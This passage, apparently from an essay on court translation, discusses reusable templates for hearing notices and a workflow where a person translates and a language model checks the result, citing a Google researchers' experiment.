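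Courts can also use templates to reduce the cost of review without making it less thorough, because most of the words in a hearing notice are the same every time. If two translators prepare the template once and the court uses it 1,000 times, the cost per notice is tiny, and staff need to check only the date, place and names.

If fully reviewing a document costs as much as translating it, the court should have a person translate it and could then use the machine to check the translation. In the Google researchers' experiment, a language model reduced the major errors in a professional's translation far more than human editors did. A translator would still need to approve the model's changes, but she would be judging a short list of suggestions for a text that a person had already translated from the original.
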